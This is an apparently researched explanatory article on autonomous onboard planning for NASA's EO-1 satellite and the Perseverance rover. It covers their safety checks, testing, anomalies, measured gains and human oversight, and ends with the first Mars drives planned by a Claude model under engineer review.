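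The image-analysis software started the change by sending CASPER a goal to photograph Erebus again. CASPER could look up the next pass over the volcano in a table that ground staff had calculated and uploaded. It then had to add supporting activities, such as turning the satellite, preparing the instrument, taking calibration images and reserving space on the recorder. Its repair procedure removed any resulting conflicts. At the scheduled time, SCL expanded the planned activities into commands and sent them.

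Nobody on the ground approved the swap, but people had already selected the two pictures the software chose between. JPL's record of the flight test lists Erebus as the first target and either Erebus or Stromboli as the follow-up. For each test of this kind, JPL and EO-1 staff agreed on a scenario about a week ahead and ran it several times on a ground copy of the satellite's computer.

Chien and colleagues put the ordinary response time at 12 to 26 days, with 7 to 14 days to receive and process an image and 5 to 12 days to plan the next one. That comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because staff could rush an important image through by hand, although it took a lot of extra work.

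### Learned detectors and a handwritten model

Hyperion recorded 220 wavelength bands, but the detectors used only 12 of them, six to find clouds and six for the scientists' other targets. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote the cloud detector, JPL the heat detector, the University of Arizona the flood detector, and Arizona State University one that told snow, water, ice and land apart. Most of the detectors compared each pixel's brightness in a few bands with fixed thresholds. To find a change, such as fresh lava, the software compared the number of hot pixels with the number in an earlier image.

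The team also trained some detectors with support vector machines, a machine-learning method that uses labelled examples to find a boundary between classes such as ice and water. People wrote and corrected CASPER's model of the satellite by hand instead of training it on examples.

The detectors also made mistakes. Clouds or heavy smoke could defeat the flood detector, and on 25 March 2004 a follow-up test failed because the first image, of a freezing lake in Wisconsin, was completely cloudy. A bad detection could waste an image or delete a good one. In the early cloud tests, the team therefore replaced the delete command with a dummy activity, so that the image still came down and people could check whether the software would have been right to delete it.

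### The weekly schedule and the daily upload

Before the experiment, scientists normally chose EO-1's targets 7 to 14 days before the satellite passed over them. The operations team then built a detailed command sequence, which took a lot of labour and expertise. The team could change it at the last minute only in extreme circumstances.

People still made a weekly schedule afterwards and settled it in a meeting. The main difference was that each day staff now sent the satellite a file of goals, which listed the pictures and radio contacts they wanted the next day. A script produced the file from a report by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed the mission. CASPER and SCL then worked out the commands on board.

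| Step | Before | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Scientists chose them 7 to 14 days ahead | Scientists still asked for pictures, but could replace one much later |
| Writing commands | The operations team built a low-level sequence | Staff uploaded goals, and CASPER and SCL generated the commands |
| Reacting to an image | Scientists analysed it on the ground and asked for another | The satellite could schedule a follow-up if scientists had set one up |
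| Recovering from a fault | Staff rebuilt the plan | Software generated a new plan for staff to use |

Planning follow-up images made the weekly meeting more complicated. A scenario needed room for the first image, for copying it into memory and for a second image that might never be taken. If the first image did not fit, the planners rejected the whole scenario. If the first image fit but the copying or the second image did not, they kept the first image and gave up the automatic reaction. JPL acknowledged that dropping the whole scenario would also have been reasonable, but when the planners did this, other images did not always fill the gap.

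Some requests came from software rather than directly from a person. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) describes a "sensorweb" that linked EO-1 to other satellites and to instruments on the ground. For example, a satellite that covered the whole globe at low resolution might detect a fire. Software turned the alert into a request, ASPEN on the ground fitted it into the schedule, and EO-1 took a detailed picture. The network had triggered more than 500 EO-1 observations by 2007.

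Scientists wrote the rules that connected alerts to requests, although Sherwood and colleagues label their diagram of this process "No human in the loop!" A volcanologist might require several high-confidence reports before requesting an image of Kilauea in Hawaii, because it is active so often, but only one low-confidence report for a quieter volcano such as Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion.

CASPER, on board the satellite, could still leave out a request that ASPEN had accepted, so a place in the ground schedule did not guarantee a picture. The satellite might have scheduled a follow-up of its own since the last contact, or its software might have newer information about the space on the recorder. Letting the onboard plan override the ground schedule seems right, since the satellite had the more recent information.

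### What people still decided

Scientists chose the targets, set their priorities, picked the detector to run on each image, and decided which follow-up a detection could trigger. In 2005, their rules could only tell the satellite to photograph a place, run a detector, and photograph the same place at the next opportunity if the detector found something.

A scientist studying a flood might want pictures on the next five passes, or on every pass until the water had gone. Meeting such requests was hard for two reasons.

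Ground staff had to predict the times of the passes and upload them before the detector ran. A prediction made two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, which matters when a picture takes only eight seconds. The radio schedule was also a problem. People had to agree on downlink times in advance, without knowing whether the satellite would find a flood and take a run of urgent pictures that should affect those times.

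Controllers also continued to manage the momentum of the spinning reaction wheels that turned EO-1, because the satellite used three wheels rather than four, which made the task very complicated. In the first two years, staff also started radio contacts by hand, loaded corrected software, and switched the whole software package off to go back to commanding the satellite from the ground.

### Four layers of checks

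EO-1 had cost more than $100 million, and a planning error might have lost it. JPL relied on several layers of protection:

1. CASPER's model contained the satellite's operating limits, so a plan without conflicts should have respected them.
2. SCL checked the satellite's state before it sent a command. For example, it checked that the radio was in the right mode and that the battery had enough energy.
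3. EO-1's original flight software received SCL's commands in the same form as commands from the ground, and kept its own independent protection against faults.
4. Operators read the satellite's data during radio contacts and could step in.

The new software also ran on the data recorder's processor, so a crash there would not stop the computer that controlled the satellite.

The second layer worked as intended on 1 April 2004, though in response to a false alarm. EO-1 had photographed sea ice at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and the software was extracting the bands that the detectors needed. The extraction succeeded, but an error in the satellite's time code caused SCL to record it as a failure. CASPER detected the reported failure, but it had already committed the first detector and could not withdraw it. SCL then blocked that detector because its input appeared to be missing. The second detector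 was due to run an hour later, so CASPER had time to remove it from the plan.

Checks take computing time, though, and EO-1 had little of it. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, report that CASPER needed about eight minutes to plan one observation while using all the computing time available. SCL originally made many more checks, but they delayed urgent commands, so instruments started late and then ran too long. The team removed some of the checks, and for certain time-critical commands it removed all of them.

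JPL acknowledges that without those checks, SCL lost "its ability to issue 'safe' commands" and worked much like the old command sequences. The risk was probably acceptable, because the other layers of protection remained and the old sequences had flown safely for years, but protection was weakest where timing mattered most.

The fourth layer also had gaps. EO-1 made five to eight contacts a day, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes at most. According to Tran and colleagues, the control centre had staff for only 12 hours a day. EO-1 therefore relied on only the first three layers for most of the day.

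### Reviewing and testing the model

A safety review produced the limits that the planner's model had to respect. JPL then used a simulator in place of the satellite to test whether CASPER's plans agreed with its own model and with SCL's, whether SCL ever sent a command that broke a limit, and whether the model satisfied the review's limits.

The old command sequences were a known set, and testers could run all of them. A planner can produce far too many plans to test each one. Each test covered a week of operations and could vary 38 quantities, such as the recorder's mode, the time of an eclipse or the number of pictures requested. Even with only two values for each quantity, one normal and one faulty, there are 2^38 combinations, or about 270 billion.

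The team reduced the number of tests by asking the satellite's operators for the normal value of each quantity. Testers then added four more values for each, two at the edges of the acceptable range and two extreme ones. Changing one quantity at a time took 4 × 38 + 1 = 153 tests. Checking every pair of quantities would have taken 17,575 tests, because there are 703 pairs and each has 25 combinations of values. The team planned to use a method from an earlier NASA experiment to cover the pairs in fewer than 100 tests.

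Other tests drew values at random, mostly near normal, to check the plans the satellite would usually run. In a third group, the simulator changed something halfway through, as a real fault might. Each run took two hours, and JPL estimated that the team could fit about 2,400 runs into its two months of testing.

The main problem was the tests' realism, not their number. Most tests ran on ordinary workstations, which could check the model's logic but not its timing. The team had only three copies of the satellite's computer, and these lacked real instruments, a radio transceiver and a working recorder. A simulator replaced the missing parts, but some of its assumptions about them were wrong. Repeated testing could not reveal a mistake in the model that was also in the simulator, and several of the errors that appeared in orbit were of this kind.

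EO-1 had already met its original goals, which helped JPL persuade NASA to accept the remaining risk. Chien and colleagues say they could therefore take greater risks than with a newly launched satellite. They had first written the software for another mission, TechSat-21, and moved it to EO-1 when TechSat-21's launch became doubtful. More than 80 percent of the flight code carried over, but they had to rewrite the models.

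### From first flights to daily use

The team introduced the software piece by piece. It tested onboard cloud detection in March 2003 and SCL in May. In July, before CASPER itself flew, EO-1 ran plans made by a copy of the planner on the ground, which showed that the plans were sound.

The first attempt to have CASPER take a picture from orbit failed on 19 November 2003. A routine memory check had to run at least every eight seconds, and the new software kept the processor too busy to run it on time. The processor restarted in the middle of the picture, and the team lost the software's logs. The engineers decided that the memory check did not need such a strict deadline and changed the flight software.

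On 8 January 2004, CASPER successfully planned a picture and its downlink. JPL had agreed to demonstrate four abilities five times each: taking a picture, sending it down, discarding data that a detector judged unimportant, and taking a follow-up picture. The last of these 20 demonstrations took place on 14 May 2004. During this period, the real instruments started several seconds later than in the simulations, so the team changed SCL's model to send the instrument commands earlier.

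The software became EO-1's main operations system in November 2004, according to Chien and colleagues. JPL's validation report gives the same month in its summary but dates round-the-clock use from January 2005, possibly because the transition took place over the winter. By 2007, Sherwood and colleagues counted more than 11,000 pictures taken under the software's control since the demonstrations, and more than 1,500 runs in which it analysed an image and could order another.

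### What went wrong in orbit

JPL counted about 25 anomalies by July 2005, four of which resulted in lost pictures. The anomalies tended to follow new software releases. Errors in the CASPER and SCL models were the most common cause, but ordinary programming errors and operators' mistakes also caused some.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2004 | SCL blocked a radio contact because the transceiver's voltage was wrong, although the reading meant nothing until the transceiver was on | Operators started the contact by hand, and developers removed the rule |
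| 15 November 2004 | Two upload procedures used different memory addresses, and CASPER received a scrambled list of goals. It kept its existing plan | Staff merged the procedures and generated them automatically |
| 1 December 2004 | The software discarded a supporting activity because it was due within 40 minutes, and then lost the picture that needed it | Staff added a latest upload time to each file and held back files that missed it |
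| 6 December 2004 | A mission planner gave two pictures the same file number, and the recorder could not store the second | Developers made the script that prepares the goals check for duplicates |
| 2 May 2005 | New ground software deleted a file while CASPER was reading it, and CASPER stopped | Operators shut the package down, and staff changed the procedure |

CASPER could have checked for the duplicate file number with a component of ASPEN that the team had removed to make the program fit on EO-1.

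Several of these repairs changed what people did on the ground, which was often easier and safer than changing the software in orbit. But each one added a small rule for operators to follow, so a planner meant to reduce routine work also created some, though clearly less than writing every command.

### Operators' actions that CASPER could not explain

On 31 January 2005, mission staff made an unscheduled radio contact and manually switched on the transceiver. CASPER's plan for the next contact also began by switching on the transceiver, but its model did not allow switching on something that was already on, so CASPER detected a conflict and deleted the next contact. The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, which removed the conflict hours before the next contact was due. CASPER did not restore the contact because inserting an activity so close to its start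 time was risky.

The team solved this by removing the rule about switching the transceiver on and off. JPL calls the solution "not ideal" but judged that it did not endanger the satellite. CASPER might instead have waited to see whether the conflict disappeared, since its original design called for leaving some distant conflicts alone. But JPL still considered the repair methods for this experimental and did not fly them on EO-1.

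Chien and colleagues describe a similar problem with electricity. If the plan has an instrument switching on at 10:00, SCL may send the command slightly early to allow for delays. If the instrument then starts before 10:00, CASPER counts its power use twice, because it adds the measured use to the use it still predicts from 10:00 onwards. It may then calculate that the satellite will run short of power later in the day and delete planned pictures to save energy. The estimate is correct again by 10:00, but CASPER may already have deleted the pictures.

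The authors wanted software that could work out the likely explanation, here that the instrument had started early. They also wanted CASPER to hold back when operators were commanding the satellite directly. The rover planner's unexplained changes puzzled its operators, and on EO-1 the operators' changes also disrupted the planner, which had no record of the reasons for them.

### The day the planner deleted everything

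On 21 February 2005, operators noticed that expected pictures were not arriving. CASPER was deleting every picture in the schedule, and nobody could tell why. The operators switched the package off, and 11 pictures were lost in total.

Engineers used the telemetry to reconstruct what had happened. CASPER had tried to separate two overlapping pictures, and its repair had left the satellite in an abnormal state that no later activity would correct. Every future picture conflicted with that state. Deleting the pictures was a logical way to remove the conflicts, and CASPER would have kept doing it indefinitely.

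JPL loaded a correction to the scheduling procedure, but two overlapping pictures caused another conflict on 19 June. This time CASPER had committed an activity that opened the instrument covers without the one that closed them. It began deleting pictures again, but each came with a command to point the satellite back at the Earth, and one of those commands remained in the plan. SCL was not allowed to turn the satellite with the covers open, so it closed them first, which cleared the conflict. The team loaded another correction.

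The episodes suggest why the team valued predictability over better plans. Instead of ASPEN's procedure for improving plans, the team flew a simpler scheme that tried to add deleted pictures back during a set period before they were due. Chien and colleagues say they chose it partly to save computing time and partly to make the system more predictable. The team also gave some activities fixed lengths, such as always allowing 60 seconds for a camera heater that needed between 30 and 60. This made the plans slightly worse but reduced the searching needed to produce them.

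Tran and colleagues report that CASPER's data packets, besides omitting the reasons for its choices, did not confirm the last command it had received, so staff had to infer the command from its effects. If the program had become stuck in a loop, staff could not have told where. In 2006, Chien and colleagues wrote that JPL and MIT had begun work on software to monitor and correct complex onboard programs.

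### What the developers say it achieved

Nearly all the published results come from the people who built the software, and the most important are the cost savings. JPL reported in August 2005 that EO-1's annual cost fell from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006, with about $1 million of the reduction due to the software. Fiscal year 2006 had not yet begun, so the second figure must have been a budget. Sherwood and colleagues instead report that the ground team's labour costs fell from $2.5 million to $1 million, and credit both the onboard software and ground automation. Both accounts rely on an estimate by the mission manager at Goddard.

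The saving of about $1 million is still believable. Chien and colleagues repeated it in their 2012 survey and put it at about 30 percent of the total, which fits the $3.6 million figure. They also say the lower cost was instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007.

The survey also reports that ground-station faults used to interrupt operations for 5 days and that automation cut this to 6 to 8 hours. JPL describes one case where hardware faults disabled the stations at Svalbard and at Poker Flat in Alaska, which together normally handled more than half of EO-1's contacts. The team could build new schedules within hours. This is a good test of a planner because people had to rearrange everything at once. The survey credits a later release of the planning software with another 30 percent increase in weekly observations, but does not explain how the developers separated its effect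 from other changes.

The developers' claim of a hundredfold increase in science return is much weaker. In tests on volcanoes, ice and floods, EO-1 collected 97,350 megabytes of data, and the software sent down 837. The developers call the ratio, 116, the increase in science per unit of data sent, but it measures how much data the satellite left out. A map of hot spots may be all a volcanologist needs that day, but someone who later wants to study the minerals there would need the full image.

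JPL then put a dollar value on this. It valued EO-1's ordinary pictures at $2.4 million a year, conservatively assumed a tenfold improvement, and arrived at an extra $21.6 million a year. No customer paid that amount. The mission's decision to keep using the software is better evidence of its value, since Goddard was responsible for the satellite and its staff could switch the software off.

### JPL's targeting tests after EO-1

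Since EO-1's mission ended in 2017, JPL has shortened the time between a discovery and the follow-up observation from hours to about a minute. In July 2025, NASA announced the first flight test of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite built and operated by Open Cosmos. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground up to 500 kilometres ahead, and onboard software searched the picture for clouds. It then tilted back and photographed only the clear areas as it passed over them, all within 90 seconds. EO-1 could use a discovery only on a later pass, after one or more radio contacts at which controllers might have stepped in, but CogniSAT-6 had to use its discovery on the same pass, so people had to settle every rule in advance.

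## Perseverance: operators check a plan the rover may change

Perseverance, like CogniSAT-6, follows rules that people set in advance. Its operators send it a list of activities with limits on when each may run. The rover's onboard planner software picks the start times and revises them during the sol, so the team on Earth approves a plan without knowing exactly when each activity will happen. Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. It has used the planner on most sols since October 2023. Nearly all the published evidence on the planner comes from the JPL staff who built it or work with it.

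### Why fixed times waste energy

On Curiosity, and on Perseverance until 2023, a master sequence started each block of activity at a fixed time. Nobody could predict exactly how long a drive would take, and an overrun could cancel the next activity and any that depended on it. Planners therefore allowed so much time that overruns cancelled activities in fewer than one plan in 100, according to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022). On Curiosity, blocks finished more than 20 percent early on average, and the rover then waited for the next fixed start.

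Perseverance's power source produces electricity constantly, but the rover's computer uses more than the source supplies when it is awake, even if idle, so the battery drains while the rover waits and recharges only while it sleeps. Planners who assumed a cold day also wasted energy by starting the heaters early and keeping them on longer than necessary.

Shorter time allowances would save energy but bring back the overruns. The ground team has to set a single allowance for each activity the night before, whereas the rover has the actual duration as soon as the activity ends.

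### How the rover builds its schedule

Operators send an onboard plan file. Each entry in it usually groups several command sequences that run together, such as a set of observations before a drive. For each entry, the file gives:

- its place in the order in which the planner considers activities, which JPL calls its priority
- its predicted duration and power use
- the earliest and latest times it may start, and a time by which it has to stop
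- the activities it depends on, and whether those must have started, finished or succeeded
- the equipment it needs to itself, such as the arm, and the parts that need heating
- whether it can run during a radio pass

Operators also set limits for the whole plan, including the lowest charge the battery may reach and the charge it should hold when the next plan takes over. The planner then works through the list:

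1. Take the next activity in priority order.
2. For each of its constraints, find the times that would satisfy it, and keep only the times that satisfy them all.
3. Among those times, look for a start that also leaves room for heating and for waking the rover, and that respects the battery and power limits.
4. Fix the activity there, or leave it out if there is no such time, and go on to the next one.

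The planner never moves an activity it has already placed in the same run, so the order of the list can determine which activities get done. Suppose two activities need the arm. One takes two hours and can start at any time from 10:00 to 15:00, and the other takes an hour and must start by 11:00. If the longer one comes first in the list, the planner starts it at 10:00 and has to leave out the shorter one, although both would fit if the shorter one went first. MAPGEN's planner would have undone its first placement, and CASPER might have moved the longer activity to a later time.

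JPL gave up that kind of search because Perseverance's processor is slow and runs about 90 other tasks. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, written by Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien before the landing, gives a conservative estimate of 60 seconds per run even without backtracking. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an average of 6 seconds in flight, which suggests there was usually time for a little searching. But the team needed to guarantee that the program would always finish, and searching makes that harder.

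The planner adds heating and sleep by itself. Gaines calls heating "by far the most complicated part" of it. Warming a motor takes longer in the cold morning than at midday, so the energy an activity uses depends on when it starts. To keep the calculation short, the planner treats the temperature as constant within intervals of, for example, 15 minutes. Two activities that use the same part can share one period of heating, and some heaters can run while the rover sleeps. Minimum lengths for naps and waking periods stop the rover from switching on and off too often.

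A second program, the plan controller, checks the schedule about once a second. It can start a later activity early if the rover is idle and the activity's constraints allow it. It can also delay an activity that isn't ready, and cancels it if the delay grows too long. These small adjustments don't require a new schedule. The planner runs again when a new plan takes over, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends well before or after its predicted time, and when an hourly timer expires while the rover is awake.

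### An early finish

Suppose a sol consists of some remote science, a 90-minute drive and 25 minutes of pictures from the new position. The fixed start times in the table, rounded down to the minute, and the predicted 53 minutes of science come from an example in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025). The other numbers are invented.

| | Fixed times | With the onboard planner |
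|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:54–12:39 | 11:54–12:39 |
| Drive | 13:12–14:42 | 12:45–14:15 |
| Pictures | 15:19–15:44 | 14:15–14:40 |
| Rover goes to sleep | 15:59 | 14:45 |

The science takes only 45 minutes. With fixed times, the rover waits 33 minutes before the drive, 37 minutes before the pictures and 15 minutes before it can shut down.

The onboard planner had expected the science to end at 12:47 and had timed the heating so that the drive could start at 12:50. At 12:39, the wheel motors are still warming up, but because the air is milder than forecast, they are ready at 12:45. The operators have allowed the drive to start at any time from 12:30 to 13:45, provided the science has finished, so the plan controller starts it at once. The pictures depend only on the drive, so they follow directly. The rover goes to sleep 74 minutes earlier than it would have with fixed times, and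 its battery begins to recharge.

If the science had run 20 minutes late instead, the plan controller would have delayed the drive. If the drive could not have started by 13:45, the rover would have cancelled it.

The earlier pictures are an improvement only if the light at 14:15 is as good as the light at 15:19. A scientist who wants long shadows has to limit the window to times that have them, because the planner does not account for the purpose of the pictures. The flight software can accept a preferred start time, but *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists this among the features the mission has not enabled and will not enable. As in MAPGEN, the planner treats all times inside a window as equally good.

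### What operators set on the ground

The planning tool COCPIT (Component-based Campaign Planning, Implementation, and Tactical) shows the activity plan to everyone at once. Engineers, scientists and instrument teams in North America and Europe can edit their own activities at the same time, while COCPIT keeps checking the combined plan against its constraints. Operators give each activity a time window, either in Mars time or relative to another event, but they can still fix a single start time. Waldram told the scientists that they still controlled what an activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

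If a group contains one observation that may start between 10:00 and 12:00 and another that may start between 11:30 and 14:00, the strict way to merge their windows is to start the group between 11:30 and 12:00. JPL used that rule at first, to avoid breaking promises to the instrument teams. Hazelrig and colleagues report that it felt "draconian", and that the teams accepted a looser rule that should work 99 percent of the time. Scientists were willing to give up some precision once they saw how much it reduced flexibility.

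Copilot, the scheduler on the ground, turns these entries into a timeline. In *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) expected it to make planning faster from the day of landing. At first, it only added the rover's waking, sleeping and heating to a plan in which people had already fixed the times. Since the move to windows, it has also had more freedom to choose the times.

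Copilot runs on computers far faster than the rover's, so it could search for better schedules. But JPL deliberately gave it the same method as the rover, without backtracking, because the rover was unlikely to produce those better schedules itself, and operators would have been shown the wrong plan for the sol.

This shows operators the planner's weaknesses in advance, and some of them were surprising. Hazelrig and colleagues say that people expected the rover to make smart choices about heating and waking. Instead, it starts nine out of ten activities as early as their windows allow, even if waiting an hour would save energy. The mission trained operators to expect this and built a tool that looks for times within the windows that use less energy and expresses them in a form the rover will follow.

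The ground software also adds constraints that operators might forget. Suppose an observation must start between 9:00 and 9:10. If the morning is colder than forecast, heating takes longer and the rover may have to drop the observation. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover wakes up and warms the hardware in time. This uses more energy, but operators no longer have to work out how the flight software will behave on every cold morning.

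Specialists still write the command sequences for each activity. The onboard planner can only start and stop these sequences, and the rover's older software checks the planner's requests the same way it checks commands from people. The planner does not control the radio schedule.

### One likely sol instead of many

If a rover can reschedule itself 16 times in a sol, checking one timeline seems inadequate. JPL's first idea was to simulate many possible sols. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype that used the Monte Carlo method to run a plan many times with different random durations. The results could show how often each activity failed and help in choosing the order in which the planner considers activities. A separate prototype displayed the range of outcomes, including how often two activities swapped order.

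The mission did not adopt this as its daily check. Hazelrig and colleagues call the original idea "simulate the multiverse" and say the team now simulates the most likely sol, fixes any real problems and sends the plan. They argue that rover work leaves few plausible orders for activities. Most cameras need daylight, three instruments share one mast, and the mast is out of use while the arm places an instrument. The team also avoids plans that could turn out in very different ways, because people have only one shift to prepare the next sol and never want to find that the rover drilled when they expected a drive.

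The daily simulation uses SSim, a program JPL built from the rover's own flight software. SSim starts from the rover's latest data, checks the plan file, builds the schedule and then simulates the sol, including any rescheduling. Operators review outputs like those the rover would send. SSim only approximates what the rover will do. Connell and colleagues note that its temperatures and battery levels are predictions, and that it reschedules at different moments than the rover because activities take different amounts of time on Mars.

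A single simulation run can miss a failure that happens only when two unusual conditions coincide, such as a long drive on a cold day. The team relies on windows, automatic constraints and the rover's fault protection to limit the damage. That seems reasonable because the worst common outcome is a lost observation, and operators would not have had time to read thousands of simulated timelines. As a result, operators are more confident in the limits they approve for the sol than in its details.

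After the sol, the ground team must find out which of the possible timelines the rover followed. EO-1's planner sent only small data packets, so engineers had to guess what had happened. Perseverance sends a snapshot of the whole schedule, and a program called AutoRML uses it to make a copy of the plan that shows the actual times. Engineers can also rerun the scheduling code from the same starting conditions to see each decision.

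### Crosscheck and the missing activity

When Copilot leaves out an activity, operators use Crosscheck to find out why. Every activity in the list is supposed to be mandatory unless someone has marked it otherwise, so a missing one needs an explanation.

Crosscheck first looks for the point in the scheduling order where the missing activity stops fitting. Suppose that activity is 40th in the order. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first 20 activities ahead of it, and it fits. With 30 ahead, it doesn't. Crosscheck keeps halving the range, and within five or six runs it finds that the activity stopped fitting when, say, the 27th was added. The operator can ignore everything after the 27th for now, because changing it would not fix this failure.

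Crosscheck then works out which constraints conflict. It finds the times that satisfy each constraint and checks whether any single constraint leaves no time at all. If none does, it tries every pair, then every group of three, and so on until it finds the smallest groups that leave no time. For example, an observation might have to start between 14:00 and 15:00 and also wait for a drive that ends at 15:10. Either constraint can be met alone, but not both together. Crosscheck shows the operator these two constraints, and the operator can widen the window or get the drive to finish earlier.

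In realistic plans, the largest group had three constraints, far fewer than MAPGEN's nogoods could contain. This is partly because the planner is simple. It never reconsiders an activity it has placed, so Crosscheck can reduce a long history to a statement such as "the arm is busy until 15:00". An operator who wants to know why the arm is busy has to look at the earlier activity.

An energy shortage rarely has a single cause, so for these failures Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first. In one example, warming the drive motors had used about 230 watt-hours and warming the arm about 160, while the largest science entry had used about 1, so cutting observations would have saved very little. One flaw in 2020 was that the list included energy used before the battery was last full, which no longer affects the charge.

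Limited evidence suggests that this helps people. In weekly sessions before the landing, science planners built plans, ran Copilot and diagnosed the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that users could usually tell what to change from Crosscheck's notes alone. Some terms confused people without a background in scheduling, and new users needed to know that the planner works in priority order. The developers ran these sessions themselves and published no success rates, times or comparison with working without the tool. The users had also been helping to shape Crosscheck, so they probably understood it better than a newcomer would. The team was still using Crosscheck in 2025, which is some evidence that it is useful.

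### From first trials to daily use

JPL began work on the system, called Simple Planner, in 2016 and hoped to use the onboard part within 90 days of landing. It paused the work in April 2020 and resumed in May 2022, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). One benefit of the delay was that the rover had completed about 500 sols by the time the main tests began, so testers could convert real plans into the new form.

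EO-1's testers relied mostly on varying typical weeks of operations. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, explain that this was not enough for a rover, whose surroundings and activities are less predictable. They tested one ability at a time, such as heating or recovery from a fault, in 182 test cases and found 59 problems. They dropped formal Monte Carlo testing because they could use real plans instead.

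Between May and July 2023, the mission team tested the planner on Perseverance three times. The first test lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio passes, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran a whole sol of real work. More than 150 staff took a training course, and a rehearsal in August used a full test rover on Earth.

Operators began planning with windows on 25 August 2023, and the onboard planner took over on 5 October. At first, the ground software added constraints that nearly always kept activities in their original order, so the schedule could only stretch or shrink. Connell and colleagues write that the extra programming was worth it to build trust. They found that getting people to agree on the new process was often harder than writing the software. A specialist in the planner also sat with each team for about six months,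 a role JPL always meant to be temporary.

The team had written down what would make it reconsider or stop using the planner. One ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day, but several consecutive single-sol plans that took 8 to 8.5 hours would prompt a review, and almost any odd thermal behaviour would probably send the team back to fixed times. It has gone back only for special situations, such as flight software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun blocks communication. Once people trusted the planner, the priority became removing the constraints that had made it predictable. The second phase lets activities change order within their limits.

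### How much it has gained

Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, over 90 percent of the sols since October 2023. It had built 10,688 schedules, or about 16 per sol. Reich and Chien give a range of 5 to 55 per sol. The rover had driven 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores in that time.

The clearest gain came when sampling failed. On sols 942 and 947, the planner put the rover to sleep after a failed attempt to collect a sample. Moffi and colleagues estimate that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, so the team could try again the next sol instead of spending it recharging. Early in the design, the working group had heard that nobody would ever sample with the planner because it was too complex and risky.

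Drives also got longer, because starting early gives the rover more time before its cut-off. By late 2024, JPL credited the planner with nearly 800 extra metres, including 75 on one drive. That is about 6 percent of the 13 kilometres driven under the planner by January 2025. The gain is useful, but nobody has explained how JPL estimated the distance the rover would have covered with fixed times.

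Operators can now mark activities as optional, which the rover performs only if it has time and energy to spare. Chien reports that over more than 300 sols, 96 percent of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 percent to the rest of the workload. The high rate suggests that energy forecasts made on the ground were too pessimistic. Hazelrig and colleagues call the practice a "lie" because the ground model leaves out optional activities that the team expects the rover to perform.

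Before the planner was in use, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) estimated that it could cut energy use by up to 20 percent and the number of sols by 25 percent for some science campaigns. JPL's later talks report the benefits in other measures, so it is hard to tell how close the mission has come to those savings. The ground shift has also shortened, averaging less than six hours for single-sol plans by March 2025. That is an hour less than when the planner entered service, but the original goal was five hours.

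### What has gone wrong

Of the 159 incident reports the mission filed between October 2023 and January 2025, 25 related to the new system. Most of those 25 concerned problems that people caught on the ground. Six involved activities that failed, and Waldram attributes one and a half of these to the flight software, three and a half to the heating data that operators send, and one to a ground procedure. Scripts produce much of the heating data, but a person has to review it, and that review is prone to mistakes.

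Some of the planner's behaviour has been hard to understand even when it caused no failure. Workarounds for the rover's older heating software reduced safety margins in ways that operators could not see, and Hazelrig and colleagues say the rover sometimes appeared to disobey the laws of physics. The ground and the rover also used three different power models, which the team had not reconciled by March 2025. Experienced operators knew how to recover from ordinary command errors but felt helpless when failures were unfamiliar. According to the slides, only the planner's benefits made this tolerable.

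Saving energy is easier than using it. The planner does not let the battery charge completely, so when a sleeping rover's battery is nearly full, the planner wakes the computer and keeps it on to use the surplus. Energy saved one day can be gone the next. Operators could have used it for more science, but their forecast was too pessimistic for them to plan on it. Waldram suggests better power models, more optional activities and letting the battery run lower.

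### Two drives planned with a generative model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that a generative AI model had proposed. This experiment was separate from the onboard planner, which decides when to drive but does not choose the route. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how the team gave Anthropic's Claude models the same images and data that human route planners use and had them choose waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. The second drive covered 246 metres, according to NASA. ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control for Two Days* adds that the model looked for hazards such as sand traps and boulder fields, and that the rover's own navigation system then took over. That headline overstates the independence, because engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover,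 checking more than 500,000 variables, according to Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a brief summary of NASA's account. A second summary, *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*, says that they also reviewed the commands and adjusted them slightly before sending them.
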